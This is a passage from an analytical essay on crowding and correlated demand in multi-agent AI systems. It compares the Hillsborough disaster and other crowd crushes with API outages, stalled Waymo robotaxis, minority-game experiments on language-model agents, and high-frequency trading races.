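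Gu and colleagues also found the same oscillations in video of the Love Parade, a music festival in Duisburg, Germany, where 21 people died in 2010. They conclude that such movements are "not turbulent but periodic". Their evidence from Duisburg is two clips lasting about two minutes in total and a density of eight people per square metre, give or take one, estimated from a single image. They did not reanalyse the 2006 pilgrimage, where people were trying to get somewhere rather than waiting in a square as in Pamplona, so the pilgrims' movement could have been turbulent even if the Pamplona crowd moved in circles.

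The two teams agree that density is an incomplete warning. In Pamplona, local speed did not correlate with local density. Flow still equals density times speed, but density no longer predicts speed. According to Physics Today (2025), nobody has ever reported a serious injury at the opening ceremony, which is more than a century old. Gu and Guiselin, in *The movements of a crowd are not chaotic but predictable*, suggest that this is because the event is short and people come by choice, with some idea of the risk.

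### How a crush kills

On April 15, 1989, Liverpool supporters came to Hillsborough stadium in Sheffield, England, for a football cup semi-final. Many had tickets for a standing terrace divided by fences into pens. An eight-foot fence at the front kept people off the pitch, and its gates were less than a metre wide and meant to open only from the pitch side. *The Hillsborough Stadium Disaster* (Taylor, 1989), the interim report of the official inquiry, describes what happened almost minute by minute.

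By 2:45 pm, more than 5,000 people were stuck outside the turnstiles. A police superintendent there feared deaths and asked for the exit gates to be opened. One of them, gate C, opened at 2:52, and about 2,000 people walked through it in five minutes. Many went straight down a sloping tunnel into pens 3 and 4, behind the goal, although the pens at the sides still had plenty of room. Taylor found that pens 3 and 4 were already so full they should have been closed, but nobody had told the officers inside that the gate was about to open.

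Surges on a terrace usually go forward and then back. This time the weight of people behind kept the pressure on. People at the front couldn't raise their arms, and some died standing, held upright by the crowd. Many at the back felt cramped but were watching the match, unaware that anything was wrong. A police commander climbed the fence and signalled to the crowd to move back. The people who wanted to move couldn't, and others behind them still didn't know why they should.

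Almost all the victims died of crush asphyxia. Pressure on the chest, from other bodies or from a barrier, stopped them from breathing in. Taylor writes that without relief within four minutes, irreversible brain damage and then death would follow. Only 18 of the 95 people who had died by then had broken bones. The death toll is now 97, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Further vindication of what we already knew* (2025).

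Taylor estimated that between 16 and 21 of the 95 dead had entered through gate C after 2:52, so most were not part of the late influx. A later independent panel concluded that no Liverpool supporters were responsible in any way and supported Taylor's finding that the main cause was a "failure of police control", according to *Hillsborough investigation* by the IOPC, the police watchdog for England and Wales.

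### Four conditions

The same terrace had been overcrowded at a semi-final in 1981. People were crushed and called for the gates to the pitch to be opened. A police inspector had them opened, and about 250 people came out. Some had broken arms, legs or ribs, and 38 needed treatment, but Taylor records no deaths. As in 1989, the crowd was too large for the space and late arrivals pushed forward, but in 1981 people could get out.

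Comparing these cases suggests four conditions for a crush:

1. The load is above a safe level.
2. People inside can't leave.
3. People behind keep adding load because they don't know what is happening in front.
4. People in front suffer harm that later relief can't undo.

At Hillsborough, the stadium's safety certificate set no limit for either pen 3 or pen 4, and there was no way to count the people going into them. The drawings gave the two pens a combined capacity of 2,200, but a government laboratory later calculated 1,693 after allowing for the actual barriers and gates.

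A crowd can trap people even without a fence. In the 2006 accident in Mina, the area was flat and nearly open, but the crowd itself blocked the way out. San Fermín shows that the other three conditions don't guarantee the harm. The crowd in the square is far above the density at which people lose control of their movement, leaving is difficult, and those at the entrances keep pushing in, yet people go home unhurt.

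Crush-like harm in an agent system would occur when some parties keep adding load to an overloaded system and cause serious damage to others who cannot leave it. Those harmed could be people who have never used the system. Slow replies alone don't qualify, even if they last all day.

### Agent cases that might qualify

| Case | Load above a safe level | No way out | Others add load unaware | Irreversible harm |
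|---|---|---|---|---|
| API outage | Yes | Rarely | Often | Rarely |
| Shared hospital radio channel (hypothetical) | Possible | If there is no other alarm | Yes | Possible |
| Forced sales in a falling market | Yes | For borrowers | Partly | Yes, financial |
| Stalled Waymo cars | Yes | For blocked traffic | Probably | None shown |

Most API outages are not crushes. They resemble crushes in that clients resending requests usually can't see the queue they are lengthening, so the load keeps growing. But an agent can give up, wait or switch to another provider, and its owner can run the job again. An agent cut off halfway through a payment could do lasting damage, but that could also happen to a single agent with a bad connection. Crowding only makes it more likely. An outage becomes crush-like when someone's safety depends on the reply and no substitute is available in time.

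Johnson imagines a hospital ward where monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators from different makers share one wireless channel. Each device decides for itself when to send, without knowing the channel's capacity or how many other devices there are. If the channel overloads, an urgent alert may arrive late or not at all.

Slotted ALOHA gives an idea of the risk. If the other devices average 0.5 attempts per slot, each try at sending an alert has a 61% chance of success, and the chance that ten tries all fail is about 1 in 11,000. If they average two attempts per slot, each try has only a 14% chance, and all ten fail in almost a quarter of cases. All four conditions could hold here, since a patient can't leave and may not survive the delay. A monitor that also sounds an alarm at the bedside would provide a way out. This scenario is an illustration, though, and Johnson's experiments used small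 language models playing a resource game.

Forced sales are harder to classify. Suppose a fund buys shares worth 100 with 20 of its own money and 80 borrowed, and the lender acts if the fund's own money drops below 15% of the shares' value. If the price falls 6%, the shares are worth 94 and the fund has 14 of its own money left, or 14.9%. To get back to 20%, it has to sell shares worth 24. If the price then fully recovers, the fund has 18.5 of its own money instead of 20, a permanent loss of about 8%. A rapid rebound like the one in the 2010 flash crash doesn't undo such losses unless the exchange cancels the trades.

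The fund can't wait, and if many others have borrowed in the same way, their sales push the price down and force further sales. Automated sellers can see the price falling but not how many others are about to sell. Unlike the people at the front of a crush, these victims also do some of the pushing, because their only way out is to sell. How serious the harm is depends on whose money was lost. A family that loses its home comes closer to meeting the definition than a hedge fund that loses 8%.

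### The Waymo cars in San Francisco

The best-documented case with real machines in public is the San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that a substation fire left 130,000 homes and businesses without electricity. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions, some in the middle, and other cars had to swerve around them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. On the day of a power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, and a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo acknowledges that the resulting delays sometimes added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

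Waymo said in a filing with California's regulator that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and that a car that has asked for confirmation waits until it gets an answer. That caution is sensible for one car, but it can cause long delays when many cars ask at once. If 20 remote workers can each handle one request a minute and 200 cars ask at the same time, the last car waits ten minutes, possibly while blocking a junction. Unlike requests queued in a server's memory, these cars waited in the street, where they could obstruct other traffic.

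Stalled cars can also trap one another. A commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. This blocking is closer to the arch across a doorway than any of the server examples are.

So the load was too high, and each car presumably sent its request without considering how many others were waiting. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes cars freezing mid-ride. A passenger in a stationary car usually isn't trapped, because they can get out and walk, but an ambulance or fire engine in a blocked street has fewer options. San Francisco told the regulator about three events in which driverless vehicles directly affected the fire department's response, and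 about long waits for emergency dispatchers, but noted that its records can't give a complete picture.

None of this establishes that anyone was seriously hurt because of the stalled cars, so the case falls short of crush-like harm. A worse emergency might have led to such harm. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) discusses the danger that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could pose in an earthquake, flood or fire.

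Waymo, which has an obvious interest in how people see the incident, attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the disabled lights. That is plausible, since the police had to direct traffic by hand. But it also means the cars added load to streets with almost no room to spare. Waymo eventually reduced that load by stopping new trips, telling cars to pull over and bringing them back to their depots in waves. At Hillsborough, nobody managed to relieve the pressure in time.

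### What bodies and requests don't have in common

The strongest objection to comparing overloaded services to crowd crushes is that a service can refuse half its traffic in a fraction of a second, while stewards can't remove half a crowd that quickly. For most agent work this objection holds, and it's why an ordinary outage is a nuisance rather than a disaster. But whoever needed the answer to a refused request still needs it. If a server drops a patient's alert, the queue gets shorter but the patient is no better off. The server therefore has to choose which requests to drop, and it can choose badly if it can't tell an urgent alert from a routine reading.

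Operators can also add capacity, but this helps only if it arrives in time and the load can reach it. Trained remote staff take longer to find than servers, and a radio channel has a fixed width. At Hillsborough, the side pens had room a few metres from people who were dying, but fences kept them from reaching it. Similarly, though with far less at stake, one machine in a cluster can be full while another has room.

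Unlike a person in a crush, a delayed software request doesn't feel pain or panic and shove, although a programmer can give it a retry rule with a similar effect. This removes one cause of harm but also a source of warning. At Hillsborough, officers took several minutes to understand what was happening even though people were screaming. A request that will soon be too late to help someone looks like any other in the queue unless somebody has recorded its deadline.

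Agents' clearest advantage over human crowds is communication. The police commander at the fence could only wave his arms at people who couldn't see him, while an overloaded server can send every client a signal to stop. This could remove the third condition altogether, but only if the clients respond to the signal. GitHub's own software failed to do so in May 2026.

Whether people have a way out of an overload depends on how long they can wait as much as on their alternatives. An overload is dangerous if it lasts longer than the people who depend on the system can manage without it. A programmer whose coding agent is down can wait until tomorrow, but someone who can't breathe has about four minutes. A ten-minute outage of one service can therefore be worse than a ten-hour outage of another.

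### Why the threshold moves

An adult takes up about the same floor space every day, which is why the change at San Fermín came at about four people per square metre year after year, in sun and in rain. Body size shifts the figure somewhat. Helbing and colleagues found that their data from Mina matched a standard European curve if they multiplied the densities by 0.7, which they attribute to differences in average body size. Layout matters too. The laboratory that recalculated the Hillsborough capacities put pen 3 at 822 people as built, and at 1,015 if its barriers had met the official guide. Still, a stadium can calculate its capacity once, post it at the entrance and rely on it until someone alters the building.

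The number of agents a server can hold depends on how long their histories are. A server with memory for two million tokens has room for 100 agents with histories of 20,000 tokens each, but only 20 if the histories grow to 100,000, so longer tasks cause cache thrashing with fewer agents. Settings also change the threshold. In the earlier example of a retry storm, allowing clients two tries instead of four would double the load the server could carry and still be safe from any temporary shock.

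Outside events can also change the threshold, even when the agents and the system they share stay the same. The 20 remote workers in the example above can answer 1,200 requests an hour. That is enough to support 12,000 cars if each asks for help once every ten hours, but only 300 if a power cut makes each car ask four times an hour. Waymo's checks dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. The company is now giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out.

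## Agents that reason alike and ask at the same moment

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's remote staff fell behind because many cars requested help at once. Demand is correlated when requests rise and fall together because the agents reason alike or react to the same signal. Correlated demand can overload a system even when its average load is well within capacity.

The shared signal may be just a clock. The 11 coding agents of April 2026, for example, all started at the same moment. Agents built on the same model can also act at the same time without such a trigger. If a hundred of them see that a server is idle, each may decide it is a good time to send a large job.

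Crowds behave similarly when they herd towards one exit. People who can't see the way out follow others, so one door jams while another stands empty. In their 2000 paper, Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek also simulated a smoke-filled room, where people escaped best when they mixed searching alone with following others. Herding requires people to see each other, but agents that reason alike can all make the same choice without knowing that the others exist.

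### How correlation raises the peaks

Suppose each of N agents sends a request in a given second with probability p. Average demand is Np, whether or not the agents' decisions are related. The variance, which measures how far demand swings around that average, does depend on it:

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between two agents' decisions, which is 0 if they decide independently and 1 if they always make the same decision. Each agent contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of agents adds ρp(1 − p). A large group has far more pairs than agents.

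The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is the typical size of a swing. At p = 0.5:

| Agents | Standard deviation, ρ = 0 | Standard deviation, ρ = 0.2 | As a share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 16% or 26% |
| 100 | 5 | 23 | 5% or 23% |
| 1,000 | 16 | 224 | 1.6% or 22% |

Even a modest correlation between agents' choices can greatly increase the capacity an operator needs. Two agents that flip fair coins make the same choice 50% of the time if they are independent and 60% of the time if their correlation is 0.2. With 100 such agents, an operator who wants room for demand two standard deviations above the average needs 60 places if the agents are independent and about 96, nearly one per agent, if they are correlated.

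Larger groups don't solve this. Independent decisions increasingly cancel out as the group grows, but when decisions are correlated at ρ = 0.2, the typical swing never falls below 22% of the group. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of lower limit for trading agents and reports that their correlation was higher with more capable models.

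Agents can overload shared infrastructure by sending requests too often, so that average demand exceeds capacity, or by sending them at the same time, so that peak demand does. Agents that all send requests 90% of the time are alike in the everyday sense, but their correlation is zero if their rare pauses come at unrelated times. Staggering their requests won't help if average demand exceeds capacity.

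### The El Farol bar

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, turned this kind of problem into a puzzle about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that had Irish music on Thursdays. Each week, 100 people decide whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. They can't consult each other and know only how many people came in past weeks. They go if they expect fewer than 60 people and otherwise stay home.

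If everyone expects a quiet evening, everyone goes, and if everyone expects a crowd, nobody does, so a forecast that everyone shares can't come true. Arthur gave each simulated person a different handful of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each person followed whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept moving up and down, but its average always settled at 60. If too many people used rules that predicted a crowd, few would go, and the low attendance would then make other rules look better.

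Arthur doesn't spell out what would happen if everybody had the same set of rules. They would all rate the same rule as the best, so all 100 would make the same choice. Suppose that rule is "the same as last week" and 35 people came last Thursday. This week all 100 expect 35 and go. Next week they all expect 100 and stay at home, and the week after they all go again. Attendance averages 50, but nobody has a pleasant evening because the bar is always either overcrowded or empty.

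Zambrano (2004) shows that attendance in Arthur's simulation resembles what game theory predicts for people who choose at random with a suitable probability. If each of the 100 people goes with probability 0.6, average attendance is 60 and the standard deviation is 4.9. The bar would then be too full in about half of the weeks, but usually by only a few people. Varied forecasts therefore keep the swings small but do not prevent overload.

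### The minority game

Challet and Zhang (1997), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, simplified the puzzle further. In their minority game, an odd number of players choose side A or side B, and each player on the smaller side wins a point. Players remember which side won in each of the last M rounds. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible history of those rounds. Each player has a few strategies and uses the one that would have scored best so far.

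With 1,001 players, at most 500 can win a round. If only one player chooses A, that player wins and 1,000 lose, although 499 others could have joined the winner without making anyone worse off. Challet and Zhang therefore treat large swings as waste. Players who remembered ten rounds produced smaller swings than players who remembered six, even though each cared only about their own score. Players with very short memories are bound to duplicate each other, because there are only 2^(2^M) possible strategies, or 16 at M = 2. *Evolution in Minority Games I. Games with a Fixed Strategy Space* describes a "maladaptive phase" in which past results don't help players predict the next minority.

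Challet and Zhang also tried repeatedly replacing the worst player with a copy of the best. When they allowed small random changes in the copies, the swings shrank. With exact copies, the population filled with clones of one good player, and the result was "tremendous waste". Each clone kept its own record of how its strategies had done, so the clones didn't always agree, but they agreed far too often. A strategy that wins by being in the minority stops winning once everyone has it. The same could happen if the owners of competing agents all switched to whichever model tops the rankings.

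### What random choice achieves

To judge whether language models handle such problems well, we need to know what agents could achieve without any reasoning. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, use agents that request a place at random with probability C/N, where C is the number of places, so that average demand equals capacity. For three agents and one place, that probability is 1/3:

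| Requests | Calculation | Share of rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2/3)³ = 8/27 | 29.6% | Place unused |
| One | 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² = 12/27 | 44.4% | Place used |
| Two or three | 1 − 20/27 = 7/27 | 25.9% | Overload |

This is the same calculation as for slotted ALOHA with three stations, where an overload is a collision. With four agents and two places, the random agents cause an overload in 31.25% of rounds.

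Agents could do much better by taking turns, which would never overload the place or leave it empty, but they would first have to agree on an order. If three agents each request with a probability of 20% instead of 33%, they cause an overload in only 10% of rounds but leave the place unused in 51%. The baseline is therefore a compromise between overload and waste, and a group of agents can have a lower overload rate than the baseline just by requesting less often.

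### Larger models and more overload

Mori and Johnson made 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds each, with three or four language-model agents sharing one or two places. The agents knew the capacity, the number of players and the attendance in the last five to ten rounds, but they couldn't communicate. They scored a point for requesting a place when there was enough room or for holding back when there was an overload, and otherwise lost one.

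Mori and Johnson compared model sizes using four agents and two places. The larger, more capable models caused an overload in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%, both worse than random choice. Mori and Johnson suggest that similar reasoning made the agents' requests coincide.

They also admit that their runs varied several things at once, including the agents' personality prompts and the way of adding randomness, so model size may not have caused the difference. They give no confidence intervals. The models are also old. The larger models were GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the smaller ones included GPT-3.5, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

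Personality prompts made a much larger difference than model size. In runs with three agents, one place and the larger models, cautious agents caused an overload in 25% of rounds. Contrarian agents did so in 70%, trend-following agents in 81% and optimistic agents in 89%.

Correlation doesn't seem to explain these differences. Mori and Johnson calculate an effective number of independent agents, which is 3 if the three decide independently and 1 if they always make the same choice. The language models scored between 2.88 and 2.98, while a control group of coin-flippers scored 2.80. The measure is imperfect because it treats an agent that never changes its choice as uncorrelated with the rest. But the optimists' overloads can happen without coordination, because three independent agents that each ask 80% of the time will overload a single place in 90% of rounds.

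The scoring also encouraged agents to ask too often. With four agents and two places, an agent that requests a place wins if at most one of the other three also requests, while an agent that holds back wins only if all three request. If each of the others decides by a fair coin flip, an agent wins half of rounds by requesting and an eighth by holding back. Requesting remains the better choice until the others request about 65% of the time. At that rate, four independent agents cause an overload in 57% of rounds.

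The agents were instructed to maximise their own scores, so the smaller models' 53.8% is close to what selfish players would produce without any correlation. Only the larger models' 72.5% needs further explanation. Correlation may be the cause, but independent agents that asked 74% of the time would produce the same result.

### Seven small models and a crossover at one half

Johnson followed this with a more systematic experiment, in which seven agents competed for between one and six places. They ran very small models, such as GPT-2, which predicted the next number in the series of past requests. A program turned that prediction into a probability of requesting, without telling the agent how many places there were. Johnson compares five levels of sophistication:

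| Level | Models | Learn from results | Form groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
| 3 | Different | No | No |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes |

When places were scarce, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 the most. With four or more places, levels 4 and 5 were best. The curves for all five levels cross when the capacity-to-population ratio, C/N, is about 0.5. Johnson concludes that this ratio, which an operator can know in advance, determines whether sophistication helps or harms.

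Level 1, however, is a calculation for agents that flip independent coins with the probability already set to C/N, not a group of language models. The agents at levels 3 to 5 had no such setting. Level 1's success under scarcity therefore mainly shows the value of knowing the right probability. This supports building randomised access into agents, but not choosing a less capable model.

The crossover may also have a simple explanation. At the most sophisticated level, average demand stayed at around three or four requests even when there was room for more. Seven agents that ignore capacity and request half the time would behave similarly. The binomial formula gives these overload rates:

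| Places | Independent, rate set to C/N | Independent, always 50% | Two blocs of three and one loner, always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% | 75% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% | 25% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% | 25% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% | 13% |

The agents that always use 50% do worse than the ones with the right setting at three places and better at four, so the two curves cross near a ratio of 0.5. This crossing doesn't require intelligence, because a group with fixed demand overloads a small resource and fits into a large one. At six places the overload rate is low, but on average nearly half the places stay empty.

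The last column shows what happens if agents form blocs that act as one. Blocs make demand swing more widely. When average demand is above capacity, these swings take demand below capacity more often, so overloads become rarer but more severe. They cause more frequent overloads when average demand is below capacity. Johnson found this pattern after adding group formation to a version with 15 agents. Overloads fell by about 12 percentage points at a ratio of 0.40 and rose by about 9 at 0.67.

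Johnson explains the improvement under scarcity differently, arguing that groups limit how many agents can herd together. The variance in demand is proportional to 3² + 3² + 1² = 19 for two groups of three and a lone agent, compared with 7² = 49 for a single herd of seven and 7 for seven independent agents. Groups therefore steady demand if the agents would otherwise have herded together, but unsettle it if they would have acted independently.

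### Copies that try to differ

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler, more direct test of whether copies of a model choose alike. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, they asked people and 16 language models to name things like a city, a colour or a number, and rewarded them for giving a different answer from their partner. Two copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27% of the time on average, compared with 8% for two different models and 4% for two people.

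The models' written reasoning showed that they understood the task. They often planned to choose something obscure, but a copy with the same plan can arrive at the same obscure answer. The models could also produce other valid answers. When the researchers asked them to list up to 100 and pick one at random, agreement between copies fell to 12%. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy reduced agreement by only two percentage points.

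Agreement varied widely between models. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time, and copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time. Ballestero and colleagues collected these data in November 2025, and some newer models seem to do better. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in two-player games, again without communication. It compared the results with a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. In games where players gained by choosing differently from each other, several smaller models scored close to the worst possible result, while GPT-5.6 Luna came close to the best.

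Two copies with the same input can't reliably choose different options, since whatever makes one choose A is just as likely to make the other choose A. GPT-5.6 Luna presumably used some difference between the players, such as which one was Player 1. Agents may therefore find it much easier to avoid choosing the same option if each has a number or a place in line. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't test their two strongest models in larger groups because of the cost. Most of the smaller models did worse than the equilibrium in a congestion game with four to six agents.

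### When everyone has the better model

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, looked at what a stronger model is worth in the minority game as more players adopt it. Suppose the weaker agents lean slightly towards one side, which they choose with probability ½ + ε. The stronger agents notice this and choose the other side with probability q. If a share f of all agents use the stronger model, the weaker agents' net pull towards their side is 2ε(1 − f), and the stronger agents' pull the other way is (2q − 1)f. The two balance when the share is

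f* = 2ε/(2ε + 2q − 1)

Below f*, the stronger agents are in the minority and tend to win. Above it, they crowd onto the side they expected to be emptier. With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the threshold is 0.2/0.8 = 25%. At q = 1 it falls to about 17%, so a more reliable model loses its advantage at a smaller share of agents.

This assumes that the stronger agents herd, each ignoring the fact that the others reason in the same way. If they could divide themselves between the two sides instead, they would keep a shrinking advantage at any share. Chong and colleagues tested which of these happens with 11 agents, some using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The table shows how many more points per round the stronger agents scored than the weaker ones, where a win counts +1 and a loss −1:

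| Stronger agents | Share | Measured | Predicted if they herd | Predicted if they divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 18% | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | 27% | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | 55% | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

The results match herding well, and the stronger agents' advantage disappears at a share of about 13%, close to the predicted 14%. But this was a small pilot, with one pair of models and at most three runs per setting. The advantage of 0.11 for a single stronger agent has a standard error of 0.13, so it could be chance. The loss at a 55% share is clearer, but it doesn't show that the stronger agents were trying to predict what the others would do. They made up six of the 11 agents, so any habit that led them all to the same choice would have put them in the majority and made them lose.

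The whole group lost out as well. When all 11 agents used the stronger model, an average of 3.3 won each round, out of a possible 5. With the weaker model or coin flips, the average would be about 4.1. The stronger agents' choices had a correlation of 0.16, so by the variance formula their swings should have 1 + 10 × 0.16 = 2.6 times the variance of coin flips. The measured ratio was 2.59. The two figures match mostly because of arithmetic, but they show that a modest correlation can more than double the variance even among 11 agents.

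### A private random number

Chong and colleagues then tried to stop the agents from herding by giving each one a private random number every round, which it could use to randomize its choice. The correlation between the stronger agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 when there were two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 when there were six, but barely changed when there were three. The stronger agents didn't regain their advantage, whatever their share of the group, and a single stronger agent lost the small advantage it had.

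One reason is that the agents made little use of the number. The stronger agents' choices matched the rule of choosing A whenever the number was below one half in 58% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Every agent received a number, so the weaker agents' behaviour changed too, which makes the result harder to interpret.

Even an agent that used its coin properly would have to use it more often as more agents adopted the stronger model. In the example with a 25% threshold, agents with the stronger model would need to flip a coin for at least two-thirds of their choices once half the group had it, and for 96% once 90% did. By then the model's reasoning would hardly affect the outcome.

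But the stronger agents' advantage over the weaker ones matters mainly to their owners. Someone who runs a shared system cares more about how the agents do as a whole, and the private numbers seem to have helped with that. With six stronger agents, the variance fell from 1.60 times that of coin flips to 1.06, and the average loss across all 11 agents fell from 0.31 to 0.27 points a round. This comes from a single run with the numbers, so it only hints that an intervention can reduce waste overall even when it fails to restore one group's advantage.

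### Twenty agents that could talk

The agents in these games all decided at the same moment and couldn't communicate. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) relaxed both conditions. It placed 20 copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, at random positions on a grid with a bar in the middle. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside. Agents could detect this only from inside the bar, but they could exchange messages with others nearby. Most of them went to the bar even though nobody had told them to.

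In all ten runs, the number of agents in the bar rose to the limit and then settled slightly above it. The agents responded sensibly to crowding. Those inside stayed in 76.5% of steps when the bar was comfortable and in 42.4% when it was crowded. Those outside stayed out in 39.0% of steps when it was comfortable and in 81.2% when it was crowded.

This is far from the swing between empty and full that Arthur's puzzle produces when everyone has the same forecast. The copies had different positions, conversations and memories, so the same model received different inputs. They also had to walk to the bar, which spread out their arrivals. Takata and colleagues didn't run a version without messages, so it isn't clear how much talking contributed. Talking may have made the crowding worse at times, since agents became less likely to leave around the time hashtags like "#collaboration" appeared in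 their messages.

When the researchers replaced the bar with a library, agents no longer gathered in groups before going in. So a model's associations with a word in its prompt can affect whether agents arrive together, which would be hard to predict from the building's capacity.

### When diversity helps

These studies seem to disagree about whether diversity helps. In Arthur's study, varied forecasts kept attendance near the limit, and in Challet and Zhang's, clones wasted capacity. Ballestero and colleagues found that different models interfered with each other less often than copies of the same model did. But Johnson reports that using different models increased overload when places were scarce.

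Much of the conflict comes from Johnson's baseline. Under scarcity, the different models did worse than identical agents that decide by flipping a coin weighted at the right rate. Those agents already decide independently, so diversity has no correlation left to remove. Among the groups that learned, different models had fewer overloads than identical ones under scarcity. Diversity is one way to make decisions less correlated, but private randomness or different information can do the same with a single model.

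Average demand also matters. Lower correlation makes peaks smaller, which prevents overloads when average demand is below capacity. When the average is above capacity, steadier demand stays over the limit nearly all the time, though by less. The agents then need to ask less often, whatever models they use. Mori and Johnson's cautious agents caused far fewer overloads than the optimistic ones, even though the cautious agents all had the same personality prompt.

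The variance formula shows roughly how much using different models could help. The 100 agents with a correlation of 0.2 have a standard deviation of 23. If half of them switch to a second model whose decisions are unrelated to the first's, the standard deviation falls to 16. With ten unrelated models it falls to 8, still above the 5 of fully independent agents. Decisions by real models are more closely related than this, since two different models agree more often than two people do. Giving agents different personas helps less. In the test by Ballestero and colleagues, it reduced agreement between copies of the same model but didn't help when the models already differed.

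### From twenty agents to thousands

Games with three to twenty agents can show that a particular prompt makes agents ask too often, or that copies of a particular model fail to spread out, but they can't show how often a real platform will overload. With so few agents, a single extra request can overload a full resource. Most of these games also make all the agents decide at once and count the whole round as a failure if requests exceed capacity by even one. Real agents have different tasks and start at different times, and a server that receives 101 requests when it has room for 100 can usually still answer most of them.

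In another respect, small groups understate the problem. A correlation of 0.16 multiplies the variance by about 1.5 among four agents, by 2.6 among 11 and by 161 among 1,000. Nobody has shown that the correlation stays the same as groups grow, and different tasks would probably lower it, but a much lower correlation would still cause trouble. If 1,000 agents each send a request in half of all seconds, a correlation of just 0.008 triples the typical swing, from 16 requests to 47. Among four agents, the same correlation would increase the swing by about 1%, which is too little for an experiment of that size to detect.

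## Markets with many fast or similar trading agents

Financial markets offer evidence on far larger groups than twenty agents in a game. Automated programs have traded with each other there for decades, and exchanges keep detailed records. Most of these programs follow fixed rules and don't use language models. They cause two problems that are easy to confuse. The first is a race, in which several traders each pay to be first to the same profit, although the profit doesn't grow with the number of traders or their speed. This wastes effort even if prices are right. The second is correlated orders, the market's form of correlated demand. Many traders buy or sell together, which moves the price and can make it wrong even without a race.

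### Why the race keeps getting faster

Some trading firms post standing offers to buy and sell shares all day, so that investors can trade whenever they like. When public news changes what a share is worth, these offers are briefly out of date. Suppose a firm is offering to sell a share for £100 when news raises its value to £101. Whoever accepts the old offer first, before the firm cancels it, gains £1 at the firm's expense, which traders call sniping.

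*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) attributes the race for speed to exchanges treating time as continuous and handling messages one by one. Even if a dozen firms with identical equipment see the news at the same instant, one message comes first and its sender gets the whole profit. So every firm has a reason to become slightly faster than the others, however fast they all are already.

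The evidence comes from two investments that track the same American share index, a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York. When the price of one moves, the other should follow. In 2005 a typical gap between their prices lasted 97 milliseconds, and by 2011 it lasted 7. Faster equipment had shortened the time traders had to exploit a gap, but the profit from a typical gap hardly changed.

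In a simple model, firms racing for a prize can together spend as much as it is worth. If N equally fast firms compete for a prize worth V, each can expect V/N. If taking part costs c, more firms will join until V/N falls to c, when their total spending is N × c = V. In practice it's hard to enter the race, so the established firms keep some of the prize as profit.

### Two-pound races in London

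Races are hard to see in ordinary market data, which show the order that succeeded but not the ones that came too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, avoided this problem by using the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* puts the sample at 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

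The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner's lead was most often between 5 and 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived after the first loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

A typical race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth showed a loss one second later. But races made up 22% of trading volume in these shares, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that they put about $5 billion a year at stake in stock markets worldwide. That estimate is extrapolated from nine weeks on one exchange, so it is uncertain.

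Other investors pay for the sniping, because firms that expect it offer worse prices. The race profits came to 0.0053% of the value traded outside races, and investors were paying just over 0.03% to trade. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that ending the races would cut that cost by 17%, assuming that competition makes firms pass the saving on to investors.

These races cause little congestion, because a share changes hands once no matter how many firms tried to buy it, and the losers fail within microseconds. Most of the waste is outside the exchange, in things like microwave links and rooftop space near its computers. Six firms won 82% of the races and also lost 87% of them, so most of the losers were the same few specialists. Language-model agents are far too slow to compete, since they take much longer than ten microseconds to write a single word.

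### Trading in batches

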